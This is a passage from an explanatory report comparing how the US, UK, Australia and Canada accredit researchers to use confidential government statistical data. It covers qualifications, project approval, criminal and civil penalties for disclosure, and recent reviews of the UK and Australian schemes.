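The cement firm, which had no contract to sue on, would also be better off under tax law. Section 7431 lets a taxpayer sue over an unauthorised inspection or disclosure, even a careless one. The taxpayer can recover the greater of $1,000 per violation or its actual loss, and sometimes punitive damages. If a federal employee was at fault, however, the taxpayer must sue the United States, not the employee. Treating a researcher as staff may therefore protect her from being sued while making her liable to criminal prosecution.

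The IRS also runs its own research programme for outsiders, the Joint Statistical Research Program. It postponed the 2025 round and, as of June 2026, was not accepting proposals.

### Education data: a licence for the university

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) licenses restricted-use data to universities and other organisations. An official with the authority to bind the organisation must sign the licence. The organisation also submits a security plan, and each person who will use the data signs a notarised affidavit of nondisclosure. The researchers can then often work in their own building, typically on a computer with no network connection in a locked room, which NCES may inspect without warning.

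This suits a research group that works with the same survey for years, and NCES sets no maximum project length. It also moves much of the supervision to the university. NCES doesn't use locked-down terminals as the Census Bureau does, so it relies on the licensee to keep the file on the right machine, and on the risk that the whole institution will lose its licence if someone doesn't.

The criminal law still applies to individuals. NCES is one of the 16 agencies under CIPSEA, and the Education Sciences Reform Act of 2002 adds an offence that doesn't depend on any special status. It covers anyone who uses NCES data, even a public file, to identify a student or teacher and knowingly discloses the data or uses them for a non-statistical purpose.

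New applicants can't currently get an NCES licence. Since December 2022 they have had to apply through the common portal, as NCES's *Statistical Standards Program* explains. In June 2026 a notice on the portal said, without giving a reason, that NCES had stopped accepting applications and reviewing those it already had. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data*, a critical report from a Washington think tank, describes large staff cuts across the federal statistical agencies, which may partly explain the halt.

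### The US penalties compared

| Law | Whom it binds | Fault element | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title 13, section 214 (census data) | Current and former Census Bureau staff, including sworn outside researchers, and local address-list officials | None stated; courts would probably require some guilty knowledge | 5 years in prison, a fine of $5,000 ($250,000 under the general fines statute), or both |
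| CIPSEA, 44 U.S.C. 3572(f) (data from the 16 agencies) | Officers, employees and agents who have taken an oath | Wilful disclosure, knowing that the Act prohibits it | 5 years, $250,000, or both |
| 26 U.S.C. 7213 (disclosing tax data) | Current and former federal officers and employees, and certain contractors | Wilful | 5 years, $5,000 (possibly $250,000), or both, plus prosecution costs |
| 26 U.S.C. 7213A (browsing tax data) | Federal officers and employees, and certain contractors | Wilful | 1 year, $1,000 (possibly $100,000), or both, plus prosecution costs |
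| Education Sciences Reform Act (education data) | Anyone who uses the data | Knowing disclosure or non-statistical use, after identifying a person | 5 years, $250,000, or both |

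## What must a researcher do to be accredited in the United Kingdom?

Under British law, the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, accredits researchers as outsiders, whereas the US Census Bureau makes them temporary members of its staff. The Authority must also accredit the research project and the organisation that prepares the data. According to the Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), the overview of a consultation on the accreditation rules, the scheme has accredited more than 6,400 researchers and nearly 1,300 projects since it began. These look like running totals, so they may include people whose accreditation has expired.

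### What section 64 permits

The legal gateway is section 64 of the Digital Economy Act 2017, which took full effect in May 2018. It lets a public authority disclose information to someone else for research. If the information concerns a particular person or company, six conditions apply:

- Somebody must first de-identify the information, so that it names nobody and a reader isn't reasonably likely to work out an identity, even by combining it with other information.
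- Everyone who processes the information must take reasonable steps to prevent leaks, both accidental and deliberate.
- Only the public authority or a processor may hand it over.
- The Authority must have accredited the research.
- The Authority must have accredited everyone who processes, receives or uses the information.
- Everyone who discloses or processes it must have regard to a code of practice, which the Authority writes and Parliament approves.

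A processor is an organisation that links and de-identifies data, stores them, or gives researchers access to them. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the Authority's executive office, is a processor. Researchers use its data on a secure computer system called the Secure Research Service. Eleven other accredited environments offer a similar service.

De-identification is a problem for the cement study, because readers could recognise the largest firm without its name. The Act doesn't define "reasonably likely", and this has delayed projects. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 23 June 2025* (2025) describe hold-ups in several Secure Research Service projects over the risk of re-identification. The panel, which oversees accreditation for the Authority, discussed how to interpret the phrase and wanted the bodies that own the data to know they could use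 discretion.

Section 64 overrides duties of confidence and almost every other restriction on disclosure, except data protection law and parts of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs surveillance. Like most gateways, it permits disclosure but does not require it, so the department that holds the data can still refuse a researcher who meets every condition. HMRC's *Information disclosure Gateways with other government departments*, the tax authority's guidance for its own staff, tells them to consider the cost.

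### Health records are outside the gateway

Section 64 does not cover health services or adult social care. A body that does nothing else, such as a hospital trust, does not count as a public authority under the gateway. A body with wider functions, such as a county council, can share its records on schools but not those it holds for social care. Researchers can still get health data under other laws.

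The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for British statisticians, called the exclusion of health and social care data a particular limitation in its *Response to government consultation on Digital Economy Act 2017* (2017). It warned that researchers might have to go through duplicate procedures, and recommended a review of all the gateways for research. It also noted that a footnote in the draft code seemed to exclude whole organisations, when the Act excludes only the data they hold for health and social care. In the government's reply, *Digital Economy Act, Part 5* (2018), the Cabinet Office said the footnote made the exclusion clear. Its answers on the research code did not take up the proposed review.

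The government has since started to bring the two systems closer. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025) record that the panel supported using the same framework, with minor changes, to accredit the National Health Service's secure data environments. The health secretary would grant accreditation and the panel would advise. But the plan covers only the environments, so an accredited economist would still need separate approval to work on NHS records.

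### The older gateway for approved researchers

Section 39(4)(i) of the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 lets an "approved researcher" do statistical research with information that the Authority itself holds, which in practice mostly means ONS data. The provision is an exception to a ban on disclosing information that identifies a person or company. Unlike section 64, it does not require de-identification, so it may suit the cement study better. The 2007 Act has its own offence of unlawful disclosure, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

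The two routes have largely merged for applicants. According to the UK Statistics Authority, the panel agreed that ONS would automatically accredit existing Approved Researchers under the 2017 Act and stop granting the older status to new applicants. Since September 2021 the panel has also overseen projects under both laws, using one set of standards. Researchers who use the older gateway now go through the same checks and training as everyone else.

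### From application to accreditation

If the cement economist worked at a British university, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) would require her to have a degree with a substantial proportion of mathematics or statistics, at lower second-class level (2:2) or better. Without one, she would need at least three years of quantitative research experience. Unlike the Bureau of Economic Analysis, ONS has no nationality test among its criteria.

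A researcher opens an account on ONS's online hub and asks ONS to check her qualifications. Then she takes the Safe Researcher Training course and must pass its assessment. The course covers data security, personal responsibility, and statistical disclosure control, the methods for making sure published results don't expose anyone. It also teaches the Five Safes, a framework for checking in turn whether the people, project, setting, data and outputs are safe. The Royal Statistical Society had asked who would pay for the training, and ONS provides it free.

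Next she accepts a declaration that commits her to protecting the confidentiality of the data. She doesn't have to swear an oath or use a notary. The conditions in the UK Statistics Authority's *Accredited Researcher* (2019) also required applicants to agree to publish the results of every project they completed with accredited status.

The Authority then adds her to a public register, unless she has a good reason to stay off it. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* (2026), a companion register lists each project with its researchers, the protected data they used, the secure environment and the date, so businesses can look up who has used the surveys they answer.

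Research Data Scotland's *Researcher approvals and training* estimates that accreditation takes three to five weeks. ADR UK, a partnership that promotes research on government records, reported in *Office for National Statistics to replace the Research Accreditation Service in April* that ONS planned to add identity checks. These may lengthen the process a little. ONS's published steps include nothing like the Census Bureau's background investigation.

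Full accreditation lasts five years. To renew it, she must have her qualifications checked again and pass the assessment again.

A doctoral student without enough background in statistics can apply for provisional accreditation, which lasts three years. A fully accredited researcher at the same organisation must supervise all the student's projects and accept responsibility if the student breaches the declaration. Both sign, and the UK Statistics Authority's *DEA Provisional Accredited Researcher Application Guidance* (2021) also requires the supervisor to promise to publish the results. Accepting responsibility puts the supervisor's own accreditation at risk, but it doesn't appear to make the supervisor guilty of a crime the student commits, since the offences apply to the person who makes the disclosure.

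### Approval of the project

Accreditation alone doesn't give the economist access to any data. She also needs approval for each project, and the application must name everyone who will use the data. According to the Office for National Statistics, approval takes about ten weeks. ONS checks that the application is complete and the study feasible, and a separate centre assesses its ethics. The department that owns the data must agree, which can take several weeks or longer. The Authority then accredits the project. She can apply for her own accreditation at the same time, so she might start work in about ten weeks, compared with six months or more at the Census Bureau.

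She can also justify her project more easily than in the United States, where she had to show a benefit to the Census Bureau's programs. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018) requires that a project's main purpose be to serve the public interest. A project can do this by providing evidence for public policy or public services, testing existing research, or significantly extending knowledge of social or economic trends. A study of whether cement makers overcharge would probably qualify without a technical report for ONS, but she must make all the results public.

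The full panel sees only some of the projects. According to its terms of reference in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026), the secure environments first check each application using a standard tool, and the Authority accredits those that comply. The panel decides, usually by email, on applications that need independent advice, and every member assigned to a case must approve it. Its members include senior researchers and representatives of the departments that supply data. It publishes a summary of the applications it rejects and its reasons.

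Once approved, the economist may be able to work from her office or home, if her university has a connectivity agreement with ONS and the datasets allow it. The whole project must follow the rules of its most restrictive dataset, and some datasets require a visit to a secure room. She can use machine learning but can't take a trained model out, presumably because a model can retain details of the records it was trained on. A project may last up to five years.

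### Four offences for disclosure

Sections 66 to 69 of the Act make it a crime to disclose information from the gateway if it names a person or company, or if a reader could use published information to identify one. Section 66 creates the general offence, and sections 67, 68 and 69 replace it for data from HMRC, the Welsh Revenue Authority and Revenue Scotland.

| | Section 66: data from other public authorities | Sections 67 to 69: data from tax authorities |
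| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it binds | The recipient, and anyone who got the information from the recipient directly or indirectly | The recipient, and the colleagues, reviewers or processors whom the Act allows to receive it |
| Fault element | The person knows that the disclosure breaks the section, or is reckless about it | None stated |
| Exceptions and defences | Many, including consent, a court order, legal proceedings, crime prevention, whistleblowing, journalism in the public interest, and information already lawfully public | The tax authority's consent, or proof by the defendant of a reasonable belief that the disclosure was lawful or the information already lawfully public |
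| Maximum penalty | Two years in prison, a fine, or both | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

The maximum sentences apply to trials on indictment, which are held in the higher courts, and lower courts can impose less. Section 67 takes its penalty from a 2005 Act on HMRC, which sets the same two-year maximum. US law allows up to five years for most of the equivalent offences.

If the sales figure that the economist let slip at a seminar came from an ONS survey through the 2017 gateway, a prosecutor would have to prove that she knew she was breaking section 66 or was reckless about it. That shouldn't be hard after the training. CIPSEA, in the United States, requires actual knowledge, which is harder to prove. Section 66 also binds the trade journalist who printed the figure, even though he never signed anything, because he got it from her. He could argue that publishing it was in the public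 interest, which seems weak for one firm's sales, but the prosecutor would still have to show that he knew of the breach or was reckless.

If the figure came from HMRC, section 67 would not cover the journalist, but a careless researcher would be at greater risk than under section 66. Suppose again that the economist emailed a colleague a spreadsheet and forgot a hidden column. Under section 66 the prosecutor would probably fail, because she didn't realise that she was disclosing anything. On the wording of section 67, the prosecutor wouldn't have to prove knowledge or recklessness, and the economist would have to prove that she reasonably believed sending the file was lawful.

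The exceptions in section 66 are broad by American standards. An economist who found signs of a cartel in ONS data could disclose them to detect a crime without committing the section 66 offence, though she might well breach the terms of her access. Under CIPSEA, the same disclosure might be an offence. The exceptions for court orders and legal proceedings also give the cement maker less protection than US census law does.

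None of the four offences covers someone who only looks at the data. The Data Protection Act 2018 separately makes it a crime to re-identify de-identified personal data without the data controller's permission, but that Act protects living people, so it would not protect a company, such as a cement producer.

### Losing accreditation

The Authority can suspend or withdraw accreditation without a court. The 2018 criteria let it do so if a researcher:

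- no longer meets the conditions, or fails to complete the training;
- ignores the code of practice or breaks a data access agreement;
- lied or left out something important in the application;
- acted unlawfully, breached data protection law, or has a relevant conviction;
- brought the scheme into disrepute;
- helped an unaccredited person reach identifiable data, or negligently made this possible.

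These grounds cover much more than the criminal offences. A researcher who leaves her screen unlocked in a shared office commits no crime under section 66 unless she discloses something knowingly or recklessly, but could lose her accreditation for negligence. The Authority may also share her details with every accredited processor, so she can't simply move to another secure environment.

The panel receives a report on each case and advises the Authority, which decides. Withdrawing one person's accreditation doesn't end the project, so her co-authors can carry on. The Authority can end a project separately, for instance after a data breach or if the research is no longer in the public interest. It can also withdraw a processor's accreditation, which could interrupt the work of everyone who uses that processor's environment.

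Researchers can appeal if the Authority refuses to accredit them, suspends them or removes them. The Royal Statistical Society pointed out that the draft criteria did not specify who would hear appeals, and the Cabinet Office replied that it had amended the criteria to name the Authority.

The appeal procedure in the panel's terms of reference refers only to applicants. An appeal succeeds only if the panel departed from its standard procedures or the assessment had some other material irregularity, so it isn't enough to argue that the panel's decision was wrong. An applicant has 28 working days to appeal. An appeals panel meets within 15 working days of that deadline and reports within 15 more, so the process can take almost 12 weeks. The appeals panel includes the chair of the panel that made the original decision, which makes the appeal less independent than it could be. Its decision is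 final within the scheme, though the applicant could presumably still ask a court to review whether it was lawful.

### The proposed criteria of 2026

The UK Statistics Authority began reviewing the criteria in June 2025 and hoped to publish new ones by spring 2026. It didn't open the formal consultation until 31 July 2026, with a closing date of 23 October. The table compares the Authority's proposals with the criteria the government published in March 2018. Parliament approved a final version of the 2018 criteria that July.

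| | 2018 | Proposed in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualifications | A degree with a significant proportion of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research | A degree with relevant analytical or research-methods training, or two years of applied research |
| Location | Processors must be accountable under UK law | Researchers may access the data only from within the UK |
| Negligently enabling access by an unaccredited person | Ground for suspension or withdrawal | Ground for suspension or withdrawal |
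| Data breach at a processor | A reported or suspected breach is itself a ground for withdrawal | No longer a ground by itself, but processors must report breaches promptly and disclose past ones |
| Publishing results | All results, when the project is complete | Within a reasonable time, with delays or omissions allowed in exceptional cases |
| Speed of processors | No standard | Processors must set reasonable timescales and monitor whether they meet them |

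The change to qualifications would admit more people who use mixed methods, such as sociologists who combine surveys with interviews. Two years of experience would be enough, and it would no longer have to be quantitative.

Processors would have to block access from abroad and try to detect researchers who hide their location with a virtual private network. If the economist went to a conference in Paris, she couldn't log in from her hotel. The rule may prevent some collaborations, but it would keep researchers within reach of British courts while they work. The panel was already moving in this direction when it accredited a data centre at the University of Dundee on condition that the centre monitor where its users were, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 22 September 2025* (2025).

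The proposed change on data breaches is probably an improvement, because a processor that could lose its accreditation merely for reporting a suspected breach had some reason not to report it. Under the proposal, the Authority would look at the processor's conduct and what it did to put things right.

The UK Statistics Authority has not published an outcome. In early December 2026, its page on the Digital Economy Act powers still listed the criteria that Parliament approved in July 2018 as the ones in use. The panel's next meeting was due on 15 December, and the Authority's board makes the final decision. The Act requires Parliament to approve the code of practice, but it requires only consultation and publication for the criteria.

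### What users complain about

Researchers complain mostly about delay and repetition. In December 2025 the panel's chair, Paul Boyle, cited a report by the Economic and Social Research Council, a public research funder, on researchers' concerns about how data reach them. He said that accreditation tests whether a secure environment is safe and capable, but that nobody regularly collects feedback on users' experience of it. The panel asked for a proposal to add such feedback. The new standards on processors' timescales would help too, if the Authority adopts them.

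The duplication that the Royal Statistical Society warned about in 2017 was still a problem in 2025. The Authority and ADR UK were then working on a single application form for all the secure environments, so that researchers would not have to give the same information repeatedly. A pilot was due to end in March 2026.

In 2025 ONS decided that its Integrated Data Service, a newer platform than the Secure Research Service, would stop accepting unsolicited proposals from outside researchers, though existing projects could continue. ONS also proposed to end exploratory projects, which let researchers test whether a dataset could answer their question before they applied in full. Demand had been low, but the panel worried that some researchers doing exploratory work might have no other way to get at the data. One member suggested that ONS provide simple tables of overall counts. The cement economist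 could then see within minutes, from a count of firms by region, that three cement makers are too few to study.

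## Why has Australia's data-sharing law, which accredits organisations, been used so little?

Australia's Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022 accredits organisations, whereas the UK accredits each researcher. Under the Australian Act, a researcher's right to use the data comes from her employer's. Parliament passed the Act to open federal records to universities and other parts of government, but no university had received data through it by the time the economist Stephen King finished an independent review of the Act in November 2025.

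The law grew out of a 2017 inquiry by the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, which estimated that better use of public data could be worth A$7 billion to A$64 billion a year. According to the Australian Department of Finance, which published King's review, secrecy laws were blocking reasonable and safe disclosures, and agencies didn't know whom they could trust with data. The government introduced a bill in December 2020. iTnews' *Government data sharing law falls flat*, a press report on the review's tabling in March 2026, reports that Labor, then in opposition, pushed for changes that narrowed the scheme. The amended version excluded private companies and foreign organisations, added privacy protections and set the Act to expire on 1 April 2027.

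### How data would move under the Act

Suppose the cement economist works at a university in Melbourne, and a federal department that runs an industry grant holds each cement maker's sales figures. Under the *Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2022), the department is the data custodian because it is a federal body that controls the data. The police, the intelligence agencies and a few watchdogs can't be custodians.

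Her university must be an accredited user. The National Data Commissioner, who regulates the scheme, accredits universities after checking their data governance, computer security and staff capability. The finance minister accredits government bodies. The department may also send the data through an accredited data service provider, an intermediary that removes identifying details, links files or runs a secure computer system.

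If the department agrees to share, it signs a data sharing agreement with the university. The agreement must state how the project serves the public interest, what results the university may produce, and which secrecy law the sharing would otherwise break. The project's purpose must be research and development, government policy or the delivery of government services. Both parties must be satisfied that the project meets five principles, Australia's version of the Five Safes. The department may not share any data until the Commissioner has registered the agreement.

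When all these conditions are met, the department and the university may go ahead despite any other federal, state or territory law. Section 23, which creates this override, has no exception for the Privacy Act 1988. King's review nevertheless treats the Privacy Act as binding, and the data-sharing law has its own privacy conditions. For example, nobody may share biometric data without the person's express consent, or store shared personal information outside Australia.

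Most of these conditions protect people's personal information, which doesn't include a cement company's sales. The department must share only as much of such business data as the project needs. So unless an agreement or a prescribed law bars the disclosure, the Act could allow the department to share records that identify a firm, which the UK's 2017 gateway doesn't allow.

### How the Act reaches one researcher

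The economist is not accredited herself. Section 123 lists an organisation's "designated individuals", including its employees, officers, members, agents and certain contractors. Section 124 extends the university's permission to them, but only for conduct within the actual scope of their role. If she uses the data outside that scope, she has no permission. Sections 14 and 14A penalise unauthorised use by anyone with a "designated relationship" with the organisation.

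The Act does not define "designated relationship". A court would presumably read the term together with the list in section 123, but the list fits some researchers badly. A doctoral student with no job at the university would have to count as a "member" of it. A visiting scholar employed by another university might need a contract approved under the data sharing agreement.

Under sections 123 to 125B, a researcher in Australia could face five years in prison because of where she works, even if she has never sworn or signed anything. In the United States, she can't commit the offence under CIPSEA, the law that statistical agencies share, unless she has taken an oath. The Australian rule covers people who forget to sign, but it also means that a researcher's training, or lack of it, may become the main evidence of what she knew.

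Section 14 covers unauthorised sharing on the custodian's side, and section 14A covers unauthorised collection and use, mainly by recipients. The amounts below assume a penalty unit of A$330, the rate from November 2024. The law adjusts the unit for inflation every three years, and an increase was due in July 2026, so the current maximums are probably somewhat higher.

| | Whom it binds | Fault element | Maximum |
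| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil penalty for an organisation | Custodians, accredited users and service providers | None | 300 penalty units (A$99,000), or 600 (A$198,000) for serious misuse by an accredited organisation |
| Civil penalty for an individual | People with a designated relationship, except those acting for most government bodies | None | 300 penalty units (A$99,000) |
| Criminal offence | Organisations and people with a designated relationship | Recklessness about the lack of authorisation | Five years in prison, 300 penalty units, or both |

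A court decides whether misuse is serious by looking at how sensitive the data were, what harm followed and how much care the organisation took. A university could have to pay up to five times the amount in the table, because the general law on civil penalties allows that much against a corporate body. For serious misuse, the maximum is A$990,000.

The civil penalties cover a case that the American and British laws handle poorly. If the economist emails a colleague a spreadsheet and forgets the hidden column with a firm's sales in it, she probably commits no crime, because she wasn't aware of the risk. She has still given someone access without authority. The Commissioner could investigate, record an opinion that she had contravened the Act, and ask the Federal Court for a penalty, without involving a prosecutor or proving a guilty mind.

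The Act defines "use" to include handling, storing and giving access to data. An economist who looked up a firm out of curiosity and told nobody would therefore probably break section 14A, though she would commit no offence under section 214 of the US census law. She also couldn't pass evidence of a cartel to the competition regulator, because the Act rules out using data to detect offences.

These penalties don't apply to the trade journalist who prints the figure from her seminar, because he has no relationship with the university, though Britain's section 66 would apply to him.

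The law treats government staff more leniently than academics. A federal public servant who makes the same careless mistake in the course of her duties pays no civil penalty, nor does her agency if it took reasonable precautions. The economist has no such protection. If she acts recklessly within the apparent scope of her job, the university may also be guilty of the offence, because section 125B attributes her conduct and state of mind to it. Universities that receive data therefore have good reason to supervise their researchers closely.

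### Eight agreements for one project

By 30 September 2025 the scheme had 40 accredited organisations: 17 federal bodies, 11 state and territory bodies and 12 universities. The Commissioner's office had about 40 permanent staff, roughly one per accredited organisation. Its budget was A$16.7 million for 2024–25 and A$14.4 million for 2025–26.

The Commissioner had registered eight data sharing agreements, all between federal agencies and all for the National Disability Data Asset. Custodians had not agreed to any other request under the Act. Holding Redlich's *Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes the asset as a collection of data from across Australia about the needs of people with disability. The asset's first release came in December 2024. The agencies behind the project told King that they would stop using the Act for it because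 the Act was too difficult to use.

Agencies share plenty of data without using the Act. In June 2024 an informal survey of 19 federal agencies counted more than 11,000 data sharing agreements outside it. Some of these probably predate the Act, and many would be routine transfers between agencies, so the number doesn't measure research access, but it does show that agencies are willing to share when they can use their own rules.

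The Commissioner's office had handled 22 complaints by the same date. Sixteen had nothing to do with the Act, and six were about how the office ran the scheme. The absence of complaints about data sharing does not show that the penalties deter anyone, because no university researcher has yet held data that the penalties cover.

### Custodians may refuse for any reason

King's main explanation is that the Act is hard to use and optional. Section 25 requires a custodian to consider a request within a reasonable period, but the custodian can refuse "for any reason" if it gives written reasons within 28 days of deciding. An accredited organisation can ask a tribunal to review a decision about its accreditation, but not a custodian's refusal. If several agencies control the same data, any of them can veto a request.

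The economist's university could therefore spend months getting accredited and receive no data. Monash University told King that its researchers waited three months on several requests. The agency then asked them to start again under its own procedure, which took another three months. On average, custodians took 39 days to assess a request under the Act, but two agencies averaged 79 and 111 days.

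Custodians have little to gain by agreeing to share data, as under other permissive gateways. King thinks agencies have become more cautious since 2017 because of large data breaches and the royal commission into Robodebt, a government scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients.

The Act is also complicated. A data sharing agreement has to meet nearly 70 requirements, spread across the Act and two codes, and many apply only if the project has certain features. Agencies that can share data under their own laws have an easy alternative. The Department of Health told King that the arrangements it had developed over decades remained more efficient.

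Some Australian custodians may be using the Act's complexity as an excuse not to share data, though. King's review cites Denise Lievesley, who reviewed the UK Statistics Authority and concluded that British law on data sharing was "enabling", even though people often gave it as a reason for not sharing. The disability project is better evidence that the complexity is a real obstacle, because its agencies wanted to share data with one another and still gave up on the Act. King accepts that some of their trouble came from the project's scale.

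King also found that the heavy emphasis on enforcement and the large civil and criminal penalties strengthened the impression that sharing data is risky. The penalties were meant to reassure custodians that recipients would handle data properly. But section 14 also applies to the custodian's own staff, so an official who recklessly shares data without meeting every condition risks five years in prison. Officials have nearly 70 requirements to check, so it is safer for them to refuse.

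The penalties probably discourage sharing mainly because officials can't easily tell whether they have complied. Other Australian secrecy laws also carry prison terms, and agencies share data under those laws every day. A simpler law with the same maximum sentence might worry officials much less.

### What accrediting an organisation leaves open

Accrediting an organisation ought to save work. The Commissioner checks a university once, so custodians don't have to repeat the assessment for every request. Accreditation would also spare a university with a thousand researchers the thousand separate applications they would need in Britain.

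In practice, custodians often repeated the assessment. Some demanded their own security checks. Agencies refused to let Monash use its accredited secure environment and sent its researchers to a different one. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, told King that accreditation was not strict enough to safeguard the sharing of sensitive data.

One reason is that accrediting an organisation still leaves the data custodian with more to check. The Act's people principle requires that the individuals who get access have suitable qualifications or expertise, so somebody must assess the researcher as well as her university. The custodian also has to judge the project. The UK's scheme assesses the researcher's credentials and the project's merits centrally, while Australia's accreditation covers the university's security and leaves the rest to negotiation.

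Accreditation at this level also excludes some organisations that have strong reasons to use the data. The Murdoch Children's Research Institute runs GenV, a long-term study of children and parents in Victoria. Nearly 125,000 people have consented to let GenV link their data, including records from Medicare, the public health insurer. Medical research institutes aren't eligible for accreditation, so GenV has to apply to each custodian separately. Each application often takes about six months, with no guarantee of access. A scheme that accredited individuals could admit qualified researchers wherever they worked.

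Small organisations may also decide that accreditation is not worth it. The Commissioner can adjust the requirements, for instance by accrediting an organisation on condition that it uses someone else's secure system. But applicants first see a single high standard, and King found that many assumed it applied to everyone.

Still, accreditation has been more useful than the rest of the Act. Several organisations told King the process had improved how they manage data. The Department of Health said it relied on the accreditation of state data-linking centres when it shared a Medicare directory with five states. King noted that two independent reviews in 2024 had found the framework sound.

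### The Bureau of Statistics binds the person and the employer

Researchers who want detailed federal data mostly go to the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), which works under the Census and Statistics Act 1905. The Act keeps survey and census answers secret, but lets the responsible minister make a determination that permits certain releases. Under the current determination, the ABS can give researchers individual records with names and addresses removed, if the release isn't likely to identify a person or organisation.

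The ABS asks both the researcher and a senior officer of the university to sign undertakings. The researcher promises, among other things, not to try to identify anyone, match the records with another list, or pass them to people outside the arrangement. Breaking an undertaking is a crime under the 1905 Act, punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 120 penalty units (A$39,600 at the November 2024 rate), or both. The ABS can also suspend access without going to court.

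An undertaking looks like a nondisclosure agreement, but the statute makes the researcher's promise a duty that prosecutors can enforce. The maximum sentence is less than half that under the 2022 Act. Yet the ABS knows exactly what each researcher has promised, and a researcher would find it hard to claim that she wasn't told the rules.

Researchers usually analyse the most detailed files in the ABS DataLab, a secure system from which they can't remove results until staff have checked them. The files include BLADE, which links records about businesses, and PLIDA, which links records about people. They date from 2014 and 2015, before the Act of 2022, and rely on agencies' own legislation. The ABS told King that the newer Act was mainly useful for a narrow range of sharing, such as giving a dataset to an accredited user when a secrecy law would otherwise prevent it.

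The cement study falls into that range. With only three producers in a region, the ABS would have difficulty giving the economist records that don't identify them. The 2022 Act could authorise the grant department to share its figures in identifiable form, but couldn't require it to.

### Repeal or repair

King made 15 recommendations and called the first three essential. King wants Parliament to keep the Act only with amendments that create a clear legal route for sharing. Broad principles should replace the detailed rules. Custodians should agree to requests unless it is reasonable to refuse, and should accept outside review. If the government won't accept these changes, King would let the Act's authorisation scheme expire.

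King also proposed a safe harbour to address the fear of penalties. It would protect a custodian from liability for a recipient's misuse if the custodian had followed the Act. He would keep the penalties. He would also scale back some of the Commissioner's powers to monitor and investigate, and have the Commissioner mediate between researchers and custodians instead. Eligibility would widen to include non-profit research institutes, non-profit service providers and Aboriginal community-controlled organisations. Some private companies also asked to be included, but King left them out for now and suggested letting the minister widen eligibility later.

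The submissions disagreed about what the Act is for. Monash saw it as a possible single route for all federal data sharing, while the ABS and other agencies with established systems preferred to keep it as a last resort. King mostly agreed with the agencies, though he hoped a simpler Act would gradually become the preferred choice.

Agencies objected most clearly to a draft proposal that would have let the minister authorise sharing in the national interest when the Act otherwise didn't allow it. The Department of Health argued that the ministers responsible for the data were better placed to decide. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which compiles national health statistics, said its own law already let ministers give directions. King dropped the idea as a formal recommendation but still thought it had merit.

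The Australian Computer Society worried that broad principles would be too vague for custodians to follow. King replied that detailed rules can't cover every case and tend to obscure the law's purpose. But by his own evidence, the original bill was also supposed to be based on principles, and it ended up with nearly 70 requirements for each agreement. Legislators worried about privacy may well add the detail back.

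The Act will cease at the end of 1 April 2027 unless Parliament intervenes. King warned that the government might have to extend it temporarily while it prepared amendments. iTnews' report on the tabling mentions no government decision on the expiry date, and it is unclear whether ministers have made one since.

Expiry would also complicate the duty of confidentiality for data that agencies have already shared. The Australian government would have to make transitional regulations to keep parts of the 2022 Act in force for those data, whereas an American researcher's duty under census law lasts for life. The regulations could let the Commissioner order an organisation to handle the data in a particular way, but the maximum criminal penalty for disobeying would be a fine of 50 penalty units for an individual (A$16,500 at the November 2024 rate).

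## How do Canada, New Zealand, Germany and the European Union admit researchers?

Canada, New Zealand and Germany bind each researcher directly, while Australia accredits a university and extends permission to its staff. The EU binds both the researcher and her institution. The laws differ most in their penalties for a leak. The usual maximum is six months in prison in Canada, a year in Germany and a fine in New Zealand, while the EU leaves punishment largely to its member states.

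### Canada treats the researcher as an employee

Canada's approach is much like the US Census Bureau's sworn status. Under section 17 of the Government of Canada's *Statistics Act* (1985), only people who are "employed or deemed to be employed" under the Act, and have sworn an oath, may examine information that could identify a person, business or organisation. Deemed employees are outsiders whom the Act treats as staff when applying its secrecy rules and penalties.

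The Act covers people whom the Chief Statistician, the head of Statistics Canada, retains under contract to perform "special services", along with their employees and agents. It doesn't mention researchers, so the cement economist would need a contract under which her study counts as a service to the agency. Because the Act doesn't define "special services", Statistics Canada has more room to admit academic work than the US Census Bureau, which has to show that a researcher is assisting its own programs.

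Statistics Canada applies these provisions in its Research Data Centres, secure rooms that are mostly on university campuses. The economist would sign a research contract, pass a security check and take the oath, and staff would check her results before she could take them away. In the oath she promises to fulfil her duties as an employee and not to disclose, without authority, anything she learns through that employment. She counts as an employee only while she performs the services, but section 17 forbids disclosure by anyone "who has been sworn", so her duty of confidentiality continues after the contract ends.

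The Act has a separate oath for the staff of companies that work for Statistics Canada, but the offences that punish leaks apply only to people who have taken the ordinary employee's oath. If a university signed the contract as a corporation and the economist took only the company oath, a prosecutor might be unable to charge her for a leak. The Act also deems a contractor's staff to be employees, which suggests that she should take both oaths. Statistics Canada can avoid the problem by making sure she does.

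### Six months, or five years if the leak could move a price

Section 30 sets the ordinary penalty for breaking section 17 at a fine of C$1,000, six months in prison, or both. The prison term is a tenth of the maximum under US census law. Prosecutors must start a case within two years of the event, even if it is discovered later.

The section also makes it a crime to obtain information without authority "in the pretended performance" of one's duties. An economist who looked up a firm outside her project while claiming to work on the project could commit this offence even if she told nobody what she found.

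The law is less clear about what a prosecutor must prove about her state of mind. Section 17 forbids a sworn person to "disclose or knowingly cause to be disclosed" identifying information, and the word "knowingly" seems to apply only to causing a disclosure. Canadian courts normally require a guilty mind for a true crime, but for regulatory offences they often convict unless the defendant shows that she took reasonable care. If a court treated the section 30 offence as regulatory, the economist who forgot the hidden column in her spreadsheet would have to show that she had taken reasonable care.

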